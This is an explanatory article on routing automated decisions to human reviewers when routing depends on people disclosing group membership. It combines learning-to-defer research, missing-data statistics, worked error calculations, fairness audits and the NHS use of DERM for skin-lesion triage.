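# Deferral to human review when routing depends on people choosing to disclose

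## How human review comes to depend on disclosure

Many organisations let an automated system decide most cases and have human staff decide the rest. Deferral is the passing of a case from the system to a human, and the routing rule determines which cases are passed. Some routing rules depend on whether a person belongs to an affected group, meaning people for whom the system makes more errors than it does for others, such as people who stutter, in the case of software that scores speech. Often the operator can learn of membership only through disclosure, the person's own statement that they belong. Members who do not disclose (hidden members) get the automated decision, as non-members do, and because no record marks them as members, the operator cannot count the errors in their cases separately.

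### From a stutter to a human assessor

*Tips for Workers* (2022) is a leaflet from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. It gives the example of Sasha, an invented worker who stutters. Sasha is up for a promotion and meets the requirements, but the employer measures "problem-solving ability" with a program that analyzes speech patterns. Sasha scores poorly and does not get the promotion. The leaflet advises workers in this position to tell human resources that a disability may have lowered their score and to ask for an evaluation that shows they can do the job. They may have to describe the disability, and the employer may ask for proof.

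Suppose the employer's alternative is an interview with a human assessor. Four things then have to happen. Sasha has to disclose. Someone in human resources has to record the disclosure where the routing rule can use it, which may be in another company's software. The rule has to remove Sasha's case from automated scoring. And an assessor has to listen to Sasha's answers and decide, rather than approve the program's score.

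Review coverage is the share of the affected group's cases that reach a human, and along this route it is a product:

review coverage = disclosure rate × recording rate × routing rate × review rate

Each rate is measured only on the cases that got through the previous step. If half the group discloses, and record-keeping, routing and reviewing each work 90% of the time, coverage is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%. Perfecting those three later steps would raise coverage only to 50%, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. Getting 70% of the group to disclose, with no change to the later steps, would raise it about as much, to 51%. The formula assumes that disclosure is the only way to reach a human. If another route, such as random checks, catches a share *q* of the cases the chain missed, coverage rises from *c* to *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. With *c* at 36% and *q* at 10%, that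 is about 42%.

Applicants' accounts suggest that the later steps often fail. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) is a study of one-way job interviews run by software, based on conversations with applicants and on Reddit posts. One poster told an employer about their anxiety and ADHD and never heard back. The poster blamed automated systems, though nothing in the post shows where the case stopped. Another poster, who is autistic, got no adjustment because the employer had no provision for any, so disclosure had no routing rule to trigger. The interview vendor HireVue lets candidates request extra time in most interview types, but an employer can turn off the request option and follow its own policy. Extra time also falls short of deferral, since the software may still score the interview.

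The last step can fail even when a person is involved, because having a person somewhere in the process doesn't guarantee human review. The Daily Dot's *Candidate With COPD Recounts ‘Humiliating’ AI Interview* describes an unverified post from an applicant with severe lung disease, whom an AI interviewer kept cutting off while he caught his breath. According to the post, the company refused his request for a second interview with a person, though a person sent the email calling his answers inadequate.

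Employers often aren't allowed to start the process by asking applicants whether they have a disability. In a complaint about a vendor of hiring tests, the ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties group, points out that federal and California law both forbid disability-related questions before a conditional job offer. AFB, the American Foundation for the Blind, adds that employers may invite applicants to state a disability for affirmative action purposes, but must keep that information separate. An employer can therefore have an applicant's disclosure and not be allowed to use it to route the applicant to human review.

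### Rejection and learning to defer

Sasha's crude routing rule sends a case to a person when a condition is declared. Research on machine learning has mostly studied rules based on the system's own uncertainty. A classifier has a reject option if it may return no answer where it would probably be wrong. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The classifier should refuse when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from refusing. If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, it should refuse whenever the chance of error is above one in ten. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the refusal rate changes with the threshold, in principle without checking any answers. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are right, and they may well be wrong for an affected group.

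*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two grounds for declining to make a prediction. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because the data lack an important feature. Novelty rejection covers cases too unlike the training examples. Sasha's recording might qualify on either ground if the program had a reject option and treated the stutter as unusual rather than simply as a weak answer. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a separate rejector that filters cases before any prediction. A disclosure rule is such a filter. It is simple and its decisions are easy to understand, but it uses no information from the predictor about where the predictor makes mistakes.

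A model with only a reject option passes on the cases it is unsure about, regardless of how reliable the human reviewer is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains a routing rule on data about where the model and the human each make errors. Its example is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them. The model should also hand over cases the doctor knows well, even when it is fairly sure of its own answer. Likewise, a doctor who judges one group unfairly should get fewer of that group's cases if the model is less biased. When the human is equally reliable on every case, learning to defer reduces to using a reject option.

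To make their system fair as well as accurate, Madras and colleagues add a penalty for differences in error rates between groups, and they assume that each person's group is known. For Sasha's employer, it is known only if Sasha says so. (Some recent work uses "defer" more loosely; in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) the expert who receives a case may be another model. A hand-over of that kind would bring Sasha no human review.)

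### Seen, on record, or told

The disclosure rate matters more for some groups than for others. Staff can see some group memberships, as when a customer comes to the counter in a wheelchair. Others, like age and legal gender, are on file before the case begins because governments record them and most forms copy them. But a stranger learns about epilepsy or a history of self-harm only if the person discloses it.

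Automation can create a need for disclosure by removing the person who would have noticed a disability. Another invented applicant in the EEOC leaflet, Omar, uses a wheelchair and wants a cashier job. A chatbot asks him whether he can stand for three hours straight and ends the interview when he says no, although he could do the work sitting down. An interviewer in the same room would have seen the wheelchair and could have asked about a seat. Any human listener would also notice Sasha's stutter, which the program turns into a low score.

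For other groups, the data never contained much that would identify them. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, take sexual orientation and gender identity as their model cases. They note that most research on fair algorithms deals with traits that datasets already contain, typically race and legal gender, and give several reasons why orientation and identity are absent. Whoever planned the data collection may not have thought to ask. Asking may put people in danger, particularly in countries that criminalise homosexuality, and privacy law may rule out collecting the answer. More fundamentally, these identities can change over time and between social settings, so some characteristics may be impossible to measure at all. A routing rule may therefore rely on a disclosure that was honest and properly recorded but is now out of date.

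Tomasev and colleagues mention a medical model meant to find patients who would benefit from preventive HIV medication. It identified 38.6% of future HIV cases. On the validation data, it caught 46.4% of the cases among men and none among women. The researchers could see this failure because they had each patient's sex on record. The average would have hidden an equally bad failure in a group that the records didn't identify.

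Asking people to volunteer their identity does not fully close the gap either, because the data may cover only a fraction of the community. Tomasev and colleagues warn that fairness estimates based on such data will be biased and very uncertain. An alternative is proxy inference, which means guessing group membership from other data. Researchers have tried to infer sexual orientation and gender identity from doctors' notes. Tomasev and colleagues object that such a model may well identify patients who never told their doctor, and so expose them without their consent.

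### Why people stay silent

The most obvious reason for not disclosing is fear of a penalty. In *The Accessibility Paradox* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision workers in the technology industry, candidates worried that merely reporting an accessibility bug would reveal their disability and cost them an interview. One of them discloses early for jobs in accessibility but otherwise waits for a confirmed offer, by which time any automated screening is over. Past experience can also discourage disclosure. An applicant with ADHD in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* stopped disclosing because the adjustments offered had been useless or had worked against them.

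Disability scholars have studied decisions about disclosure for decades. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reviews that literature and adds interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. The starting point is the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of stigma, in which people with a discrediting trait that others cannot see must keep deciding whether to tell, whom, how and when. Shame or the dread of being judged, even by a machine, can keep people from disclosing even when they foresee no penalty. One participant, who is proud to be disabled, uses ChatGPT without an account so that it cannot build up a picture of them and judge them on it.

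Others do not mention their condition because they do not know it matters. A wheelchair user told Taheri and colleagues that they had never named their condition to ChatGPT but would have if it had asked. A participant with hearing loss had no reason to mention it because they typed their questions. Saying nothing was sensible given what they knew. Someone facing an automated decision usually knows less. Applicants in the study of AI interviews could not tell whether the software was judging their eye contact or their facial expressions, and a person who does not know what a system measures can hardly tell that their condition will distort the measurement.

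Some people would not realise the question applied to them. A man who has turned up the television a little every year may never have thought of himself as hard of hearing, let alone disabled. Interview studies can easily miss people like him. Taheri and colleagues recruited adults who identified themselves as disabled, largely through disability organisations. A study of disclosure more or less has to recruit this way, but it makes the people furthest from disclosing the least likely to take part.

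Finally, people usually have to disclose again to each new audience, and those with invisible impairments do most of this work. One of the 12 has a script that names their conditions and the accommodation they need. If a person discloses to each new office with probability 0.8, independently each time, the chance that three offices in a row all know is about one half.

A routing rule can also easily miss people who state what they need without naming their condition. Asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 first described an instruction, such as asking it to leave out stray punctuation because they use a screen reader. Similarly, the applicant with ADHD who no longer discloses asks employers to spread long interviews over several days and calls it a scheduling problem. A rule that requires a named condition or a ticked box marked "disability" will not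 send these people to human review.

### What kind of gap silence leaves

Twelve interviews cannot establish a disclosure rate, and welfare agencies and banks are better places to look for one. But the reasons people give for their choices affect what an operator can learn from its records. Following work by Donald Rubin in 1976, statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether it is missing.

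Data are missing completely at random when the absence has nothing to do with the person, as when a scanner jams and loses a few pages by chance. The remaining pages are then a fair sample of the whole. Experimenters often create gaps of this kind because they are easy to make. For example, *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) tests robustness by deleting marital status at random from 1% of the records in a standard dataset.

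Data are confusingly called "missing at random" when their absence depends only on recorded information. Suppose older patients skip an online question about exercise more often than younger ones, but among patients of the same age, those who skip it exercise as much as those who answer. An analyst who knows everyone's age can correct for the missing answers by giving more weight to the older patients who replied.

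Data are missing not at random when the absence depends on the missing value itself, or on something else unrecorded that is related to the outcome. An example is a survey in which heavy drinkers leave the question about alcohol blank. Reweighting by age or sex cannot recover their answers, and no one can tell from the survey data alone how far off the average is.

Disclosure almost inevitably produces the last kind of gap, because only members of the group have anything to disclose. The gap is seldom visible in the data, since an unticked box may mean "I am not a member" or "I would rather not say", and a database will usually store both as a no. Machine learning researchers call this positive and unlabelled data, meaning that some records are known to be members and the rest are a mix of members and non-members.

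Whether the members who disclose resemble those who don't depends on why the others stay silent. If the people with the most severe stutters are also the most afraid of losing the job, the disclosed cases will make the software look better than it is for the whole group. If the silent members mainly have mild stutters and don't think the question applies to them, the disclosed cases will make the software look worse than it is. The employer's files are consistent with either explanation.

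The gap extends to the human decisions. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case, whereas staff in a working system see only the cases the existing rule sends them. In fraud detection, that might be the hardest 5% of purchases. One proposed remedy is to model reviewers' decisions on the cases they saw and use the model to predict the rest, but this fails when the two sets of cases differ in kind, as they will whenever cases are not routed at random. Under a disclosure rule, each person's choice about whether to disclose determines which cases reach reviewers.

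## What a learned deferral rule does with people who stay silent

A routing rule trained on past cases can weigh a disclosure together with everything else in the file. But a group member who doesn't disclose has the same blank disclosure field as a non-member, so any rule will treat the two the same way if the rest of their files match. How much this matters depends on the size of the group, the error rates of the model and the human, and people's reasons for staying silent.

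### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Suppose the model is fixed and every wrong decision is equally bad. Write *x* for the recorded features of a case and *d* for the disclosure field, which holds either a disclosure or a blank. The best rule defers a case when

P(model wrong | *x*, *d*) > P(human wrong | *x*, *d*) + *c*(*x*)

where *c*(*x*) is the cost of a review, measured in errors. An operator who sets *c* at 0.02 is willing to pay for up to fifty reviews to prevent one error.

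Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved a closely related result for an operator who can also choose the model. Their loss function counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it defers. The best rule sends a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's most likely answer. A review cost can be added to this comparison without changing the argument.

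Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train a single model to choose either an ordinary answer or "defer". Their loss favours "defer" only on past cases the expert got right. They prove that minimising this loss over all possible functions gives the best rule.

They also allow the expert to know things the model does not, and mention privacy as one reason. That fits Sasha's case, since any assessor would notice the stutter. But the routing happens before an assessor hears anything, so the rule can use only *x* and *d*.

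For silent cases, the model's error probability is therefore an average. If *h*(*x*) is the share of hidden members among silent cases with features *x*, then

P(model wrong | *x*, silent) = *h*(*x*) · *e*<sub>hidden</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *h*(*x*)) · *e*<sub>others</sub>(*x*)

where the two *e*'s are the model's error rates for hidden members and for non-members. A hidden member with a 90% chance of a wrong decision gets the same routing as a non-member with the same features and a 1% chance.

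### Ten thousand cases

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 cases, 1,000 belong to the affected group. The model is wrong on 5% of cases outside the group and 30% inside it. A human is wrong on 8% of cases both inside and outside the group, and reviews cost nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, the other features carry no information about membership or error, so the deferral rule can distinguish cases only by the disclosure field.

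If the model decides everything, it makes 450 errors outside the group and 300 inside, 750 in all. If the whole group discloses, humans take those 1,000 cases and make 80 errors, and the total falls to 530. So disclosure can prevent at most 220 errors. (Sending all 10,000 cases to humans would produce 800 errors, which is worse than using the model alone.)

Suppose 40% of the group discloses, and that willingness to disclose is unrelated to how badly the model handles a person. Humans make 32 errors on the 400 disclosed cases. The model makes 180 on the 600 members who don't disclose and 450 on everyone else. The total is 662 errors, a reduction of 88, which is 40% of the possible 220.

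The model gets 630 of the 9,600 silent cases wrong, or 6.6%. A human would get 8% wrong, so the best rule by the operator's measure leaves them all with the model. Deferring every silent case would prevent 132 errors among hidden members but cause 270 among non-members.

The average for silent cases exceeds 8% only if hidden members make up more than 12% of those cases, because 0.05 + 0.25*h* equals 0.08 when *h* is 0.12. Here they make up 6.25%. Even if nobody disclosed, they would make up 10% and the average would be 7.5%, so silent cases in this population go unreviewed at any disclosure rate. Any review cost raises the required share further. At *c* = 0.02, hidden members would have to make up more than 20% of silent cases.

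With a larger group, disclosure by some members can take review away from the others. Suppose the group makes up 1,500 of the 10,000 cases. If nobody discloses, the model's average error is 8.75%, so the best rule defers every case and humans make 800 errors. If 40% of the group discloses, the remaining members are only 9.6% of the silent cases, and the rule sends every silent case to the model. Total errors fall from 800 to 743, but errors among the 900 group members who stayed silent rise from 72 to 270. The rule switches once about 23% of the group has disclosed.

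Real files usually contain other features that say something about membership. If some combination of them picks out 1,000 silent cases of which 300 belong to hidden members, the model's error there averages 12.5% and a learned rule will defer that block. This is proxy inference in effect, even if nobody set out to guess who belongs to the group. (A model's own uncertainty score can sometimes do similar work.)

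### When the people most at risk disclose least

We can split the earlier group of 1,000 into a lower-risk half and a higher-risk half. The model is wrong on 20% of cases in the lower-risk half, where 60% of people disclose, and on 40% of cases in the higher-risk half, where only 20% disclose. Across the whole group, the model's average error rate is still 30% and the disclosure rate is still 40%, so review coverage has not changed.

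The people who disclose are no longer typical of the group. Of the 400 who disclose, 300 come from the lower-risk half, and the model would have been wrong on 25% of the 400. Of the 600 who stay silent, 400 come from the higher-risk half, and the model is wrong on 33.3% of the 600. The total is 682 errors, a gain of 68. Review reaches 40% of the group but delivers only 31% of the possible gain.

If 60% of the higher-risk half and 20% of the lower-risk half disclose, the same arithmetic gives 642 errors and 49% of the possible gain.

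| Who discloses | Errors, non-members | Errors, disclosers | Errors, hidden members | Total | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 450 | – | 300 | 750 | 0% |
| 40%, mostly lower-risk | 450 | 32 | 200 | 682 | 31% |
| 40%, regardless of risk | 450 | 32 | 180 | 662 | 40% |
| 40%, mostly higher-risk | 450 | 32 | 160 | 642 | 49% |
| Everybody | 450 | 80 | – | 530 | 100% |

An operator can measure part of this by running the model in the background on disclosed cases. When mostly lower-risk people disclose, the model would have made 100 errors on the 400 disclosed cases and the humans made 32, so review removed 17 errors per hundred cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) treats such comparisons as causal questions about what deferral changes, which the combined system's accuracy does not show. But an effect measured on people who disclose may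 not hold for those who stay silent. Among these hidden members, review would have removed about 25 errors per hundred cases. An operator who assumed 17 would underestimate the value of reaching them by about a third.

### Why the records fit several explanations

Stay with the case where mostly lower-risk people disclose, and suppose the operator eventually learns the right answer in every silent case. This is generous, since an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The operator counts 650 errors in 9,600 silent cases, or 6.8%. From that one figure it would have to work out the number of hidden members, the model's error rate among them and its error rate among non-members. Each row of this table fits the count exactly:

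| Hidden members | Model error among them | Model error among non-members | Errors saved if humans reviewed every hidden member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8% | 0 |
| 300 | 61.7% | 5% | 161 |
| 600 (the truth) | 33.3% | 5% | 152 |
| 850 | 25% | 5% | 144.5 |
| 1,700 | 15% | 5% | 119 |

In the row with 850 hidden members, those members have the same 25% error rate as the disclosers, so disclosure appears to be unrelated to risk, and the group has 1,250 members rather than 1,000. An operator may be tempted to assume this, and nothing in its files would contradict it. More cases would not help, because a million cases in the same proportions would fit all five rows equally well. Statisticians say that a quantity is not identified when even unlimited data of the kind available could not determine its value.

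The same limit applies to missing data generally. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) explain that an analyst can test whether data are missing completely at random. But no test on the data can distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random", because that would require the missing values themselves. They rejected complete randomness in all three datasets they examined, which cover US incomes, criminal defendants in Florida and passengers on the *Titanic*. They also found that rows with missing values were usually fairer than complete rows, so missing data do not always hide worse treatment. However, the missing values were in entries like occupation and age, not in group membership.

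Whichever row is true, the rule leaves all silent cases with the model, because their average error rate is 6.8%. The operator cannot work out whom the errors affect, or whether it is worth paying to find hidden members. Finding them could save anywhere from 0 to 161 errors. Most of that range comes from the non-member error rate. A change of one percentage point in that rate changes the saving by about 90 errors, whereas 300 more hidden members change it by 9. An operator with money for only one investigation should probably test the model on known non-members.

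### Bounds, outside estimates and follow-up samples

Researchers can bound a quantity even when their data don't identify it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) does this for disparities in problems such as lending, where the lender's data don't include race. It combines the lender's data with a second dataset that has race but no outcomes, linking the two through proxy variables that appear in both. The result is the set of all disparities compatible with both datasets, and the width of that set measures how much remains unknown.

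In the worked population, suppose an outside survey shows that the group makes up 10% of applicants, or 1,000 people, so 600 must be hidden. Their error rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because they could account for none of the 650 errors or for 600 of them. If tests on known non-members also show that the model's error rate for non-members is between 4% and 6%, non-members account for 360 to 540 errors. The hidden members account for the rest, so their error rate is between 18% and 48%. That whole range is above the human's 8%, so review would help them.

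Outside surveys seldom describe the applicants exactly. If the group's share could be anything from 8% to 12%, the range widens to 15–71%, which is still above 8%.

The operator can estimate the error rate among group members who stayed silent with a follow-up sample, by drawing silent cases at random, asking those people in confidence whether they belong to the group, and establishing the right decision for each. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 62 hidden members, enough to put their error rate roughly between 22% and 45%. Narrowing that range to five points either side of the estimate would take around 5,500 of the 9,600 silent cases. People who kept quiet the first time may well do so again. If those at highest risk refuse the follow-up too, its estimate will be too low, for the same reason the estimate from disclosers was.

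Adding noise to the answers can make the question safer. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) uses randomised response, in which each person reports their true group with a fixed probability and a false one otherwise. No single answer proves which group a person belongs to, but the operator knows the probability and can correct the totals for it.

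Suppose all 9,600 silent people answer, each truthfully with probability three quarters. About 2,700 say yes, of whom only 450 are members. The model's error rate is 9.7% among those who say yes and 5.6% among those who say no, a gap of 4 points. Solving two linear equations recovers the true rates of 33.3% for members and 5% for non-members, a gap of 28 points. Mozannar and colleagues derive corrections of this kind for several measures of fairness and show that the uncorrected figures understate discrimination. The corrected estimates are less precise, so noisier answers require more people. A frightened person may also say no, whatever the instructions are.

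Noisy answers could even affect routing. The model's average error on the 2,700 people who say yes is above 8%, so the best rule would defer all of them. That would send 450 of the 600 hidden members to a human, but it would take 2,700 reviews to prevent about 46 errors.

### Training on the people who disclosed

Mozannar and colleagues also consider people who decide for themselves whether to report their group. They write *t*(*x*, *y*, *a*) for the probability that someone with features *x*, true outcome *y* and group *a* reports. If this probability is the same for everyone, training works with a small change, which is to use every record to reduce errors but only records that include a reported group to check fairness. Adding records without a reported group improves the accuracy guarantee, but the fairness guarantee depends on how many people reported.

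If some people are more likely to disclose than others, estimates based on those who disclose may be wrong however many there are. The estimates approach the truth as more people disclose if, within each group, disclosure is independent of whatever the analyst is measuring. Whether that holds can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose applicants who would do the job well disclose more often than those who would not, and nothing else affects disclosure. Error rates calculated separately for good and bad applicants will still be right, but the overall error rate generally won't be, because good applicants are overrepresented among those who disclose.

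The population in the worked example violates the condition when mostly lower-risk people disclose. More data would bring the operator's estimate closer to 25%, while the group's true error rate is 30%. The proof also requires everyone, including non-members, to have some chance of reporting whether they belong to the group. If only members ever tick the disclosure box, this requirement fails and the labelled records contain no comparison group.

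Filling in missing group membership with proxies is also risky. Mozannar and colleagues point out that when features do not fully determine membership, a proxy computed from features alone gives wrong answers for some fairness measures, even with unlimited data. A proxy that also uses the true outcome avoids this, but building one requires data on group membership.

The shortage of human decisions that Leitão and colleagues describe also affects training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper on routing among several experts, assumes that training examples come with correct labels and observed expert outputs, and does not analyze missing annotations. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is closer to practice. It studies a system that keeps its language model fixed and learns its routing rule during use, only from human feedback on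 deferred cases. In the worked population, the operator's estimates for the 400 disclosers would keep improving, but the system would never receive a human decision on any of the 9,600 silent cases that could show the rule was wrong. Sending a few silent cases to review at random would provide some of this missing feedback.

Adding a fairness requirement does not solve this if the requirement uses the same field. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) derive the best rule for an operator who must also cap the number of reviews or limit the gap between groups. They allow the rule to randomise because they prove that finding the best non-random rule under a review cap is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They also warn that a fair model and a fair human can be unfair in combination,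 depending on which cases each one decides.

The simplest form of Charusaie and Samadi's group fairness formulas assumes that each person's group is among the features. If the operator uses the disclosure field instead, and mostly lower-risk people disclose, the error rate after deferral is 8% for people who disclosed and 6.8% for people who didn't. This gap meets a requirement to stay below 2 points, but the true error rates are 23.2% for the affected group and 5% for everyone else.

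### Deferring because something may be hidden

A confounder is a factor that influences both a past decision and its result. If it is missing from the records, a system trained on those decisions can learn the wrong relationship between decisions and results. Gao and Yin (2023) build a deferral rule for this situation in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*.

Their toy example, retold with patients, has two types, A and B, that are equally common and look identical in the records. Each patient gets a risk score, and lower is better. Type A patients score −2 if treated and 0 if not. Type B patients score 0 if treated and −1 if not. The doctor can partly tell them apart at the bedside and treats 80% of type A and 20% of type B, for an average score of −1.2. Treating everyone would score −1. But most of the treated patients in the records are type A, so treatment appears to score −1.6.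 A system that relies on the records would therefore replace the doctor with a policy of treating everyone, which would worsen the average score from −1.2 to −1.

Gao and Yin address this by setting a limit, Γ, on how far unrecorded information may have shifted the odds of treatment. Γ = 1 means the unrecorded information had no influence. In the example, the odds of treatment based on the records are even, but the doctor's odds of treating a type A patient are four to one, so Γ is 4. The system then calculates the worst average score for treatment within this limit. The result is −1, which is worse than the doctor's −1.2 (lower is better), so the doctor keeps the cases.

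Gao and Yin tested the method with simulated decision-makers on data from home-equity credit applications and a stroke trial, and on sentences labelled by five real annotators. In the credit and stroke tests, it did best when Γ matched the true amount of hidden information. Setting Γ too high made it less effective but still better than the baseline policy of never treating. Someone still has to choose or estimate Γ, and Gao and Yin list the strictness of the underlying model as a limitation. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) had earlier applied similar caution to treatment recommendations. In a test that hid one variable from a standard dataset, the error rate fell as the rule deferred more of the least certain recommendations.

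Hidden membership is a confounder of this sort if past human decision-makers could notice it and acted on it, as an interviewer might with a stutter. The method then gives a reason to keep human reviewers whether or not anyone discloses. But it still routes by recorded features, so hidden members reach a human only along with everybody whose file looks like theirs, which in the worked population means all 9,600 silent cases. If an operator never learns the outcomes of silent cases and defers all of them to be safe, errors among hidden members fall from 200 to 48, but total errors rise from 682 to 800. The method also needs a history of human decisions, and an operator that automated years ago may have only the model's decisions for people who stay silent.

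### Audits with missing group labels

The same gaps affect audits. US health insurers often require prior authorisation, a check that a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. Anterior sells software that recommends either approving a request or escalating it to a human. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited their own company's product on 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed. They counted any disagreement between the software and the nurse as an error, and treated 5 percentage points as the smallest difference in error rates that would matter.

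For sex, the audit had 6,505 usable cases and found error rates of 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, a gap well within the tolerance. It had only 920 usable cases for race, which the auditors took from the clinical documents. They excluded the 6,226 cases (86.9%) in which the documents did not state it. The error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, but the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, against the 80% the auditors required. After they adjusted for the insurers' guidelines, the plausible range for the gap extended beyond 5 points. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive.

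They attribute this to the small number of cases. A larger sample with the same gaps would narrow the range, but only for patients whose race was recorded. Based on the published figures, the software erred on about 7.2% of cases with a recorded race and 5.9% of the rest. Chance could explain that difference, so it is unclear whether the two groups differ. The software made roughly 367 errors on cases with no recorded race. If a fifth of the patients with no recorded race were non-white, the error rate for those non-white patients could be anything from zero to about 29%.

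Missing labels may do less damage than this suggests. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on US census data. Each audit compared five ways of training a model, some designed to reduce gaps between groups, and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed (37.3% of comparisons versus 53.8%).

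This held even when labels were scarcer for some groups than for others. In one setting, a majority group kept 10% of its labels and every other group kept 2.5%, and the recommendation changed in 44.6% of comparisons. Only hiding every label raised the figure above the rerun rate, to 60.2%. Much of that came from methods that produced identical models without labels. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

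The comparison is not perfectly even, because the reruns also drew different rows of data, which gave their results another reason to differ. More importantly, Tomar hid labels only from the training methods. The simulated auditor still used the true labels to measure each group's errors and choose the recommendation. So the experiment shows that a choice among training methods can stay the same when training labels are missing, if the auditor still knows who belongs to each group. An operator that relies on disclosure doesn't have that information, and in the worked population it can identify only 400 of the 1,000 members. Tomar's simulated losses also depended on a person's group and not on how badly the model treated them, so they leave out the pattern that reduced the gain from 40% to 31%.

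Tomar proposes that every audit report state how many records lack a label, and whether labels are missing at random or depending on the group. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, already requires published bias audits to count the people whose category is unknown. An operator that asks everyone and stores "no" and "prefer not to say" separately could supply that count. It would need data from outside its own files to learn whether the people who declined are the ones its model handles worst.

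## Skin cancer triage in the NHS, where skin colour triggers a second reader

Some NHS hospitals use software to classify suspicious moles as harmless and end patients' urgent referrals without a clinician looking at the pictures. The software is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by Skin Analytics. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, approved it for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) set the condition that people with black or brown skin should get a review by a healthcare professional. Like the rule for Sasha's stutter, this one routes people by group membership, but patients don't have to declare anything because the member of staff photographing their skin can see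 its colour.

### From photograph to discharge

A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, which should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that over 650,000 people were referred in 2023/24. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer.

At a hospital that uses DERM, the patient first sees a clinical photographer or a healthcare assistant, who takes a medical history, records consent, checks that DERM can assess the lesion, and photographs it with a smartphone and a magnifying skin lens. DERM puts the lesion in one of seven categories, from benign to melanoma (the most dangerous common skin cancer), and picks the most serious one if several fit. If DERM classifies every lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. Otherwise an NHS dermatologist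 looks at the pictures and decides what to do.

In a "second read", a clinician checks the cases DERM would discharge and either agrees or refers the patient to a hospital dermatologist. A poor second reader can waste appointments but can't add to the cancers missed, since all these patients would otherwise be discharged. This matters because Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians, too, are less accurate on darker skin. Under learning to defer, their lower accuracy could be a reason to leave cases with the model.

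### The evidence behind the condition

Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for NICE in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*. They estimate that DERM flags 96.1% of cancers (sensitivity; 95% confidence interval 95.4% to 96.8%) and correctly rules out cancer in 65.4% of other lesions (specificity; 95% confidence interval 64.7% to 66.1%). They report trial data suggesting that, if DERM were used alone, about 1% of people would go home with an undetected cancer, mostly basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads.

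NICE's *Committee discussion* covers two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Study | Assessor | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Participants with black skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) | 0% |
| DERM-003 | Dermatologist, in person | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) | 0% |
| DERM-005 | DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) | 1% |
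| DERM-005 | Dermatologist, from photographs | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) | 1% |

The committee saw no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, though neither study formally tested whether they were equivalent. But the last column shows that these results provide little evidence about how DERM performs on black skin. Larger studies would add that evidence only slowly, because fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people.

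In the comments collected in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, Skin Analytics reported that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions in people with skin types 5 and 6, the two darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and had found all 27 cancers among them. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 87%. Even if DERM caught only 90% of cancers in this group, it would have about a 6% chance of finding all 27.

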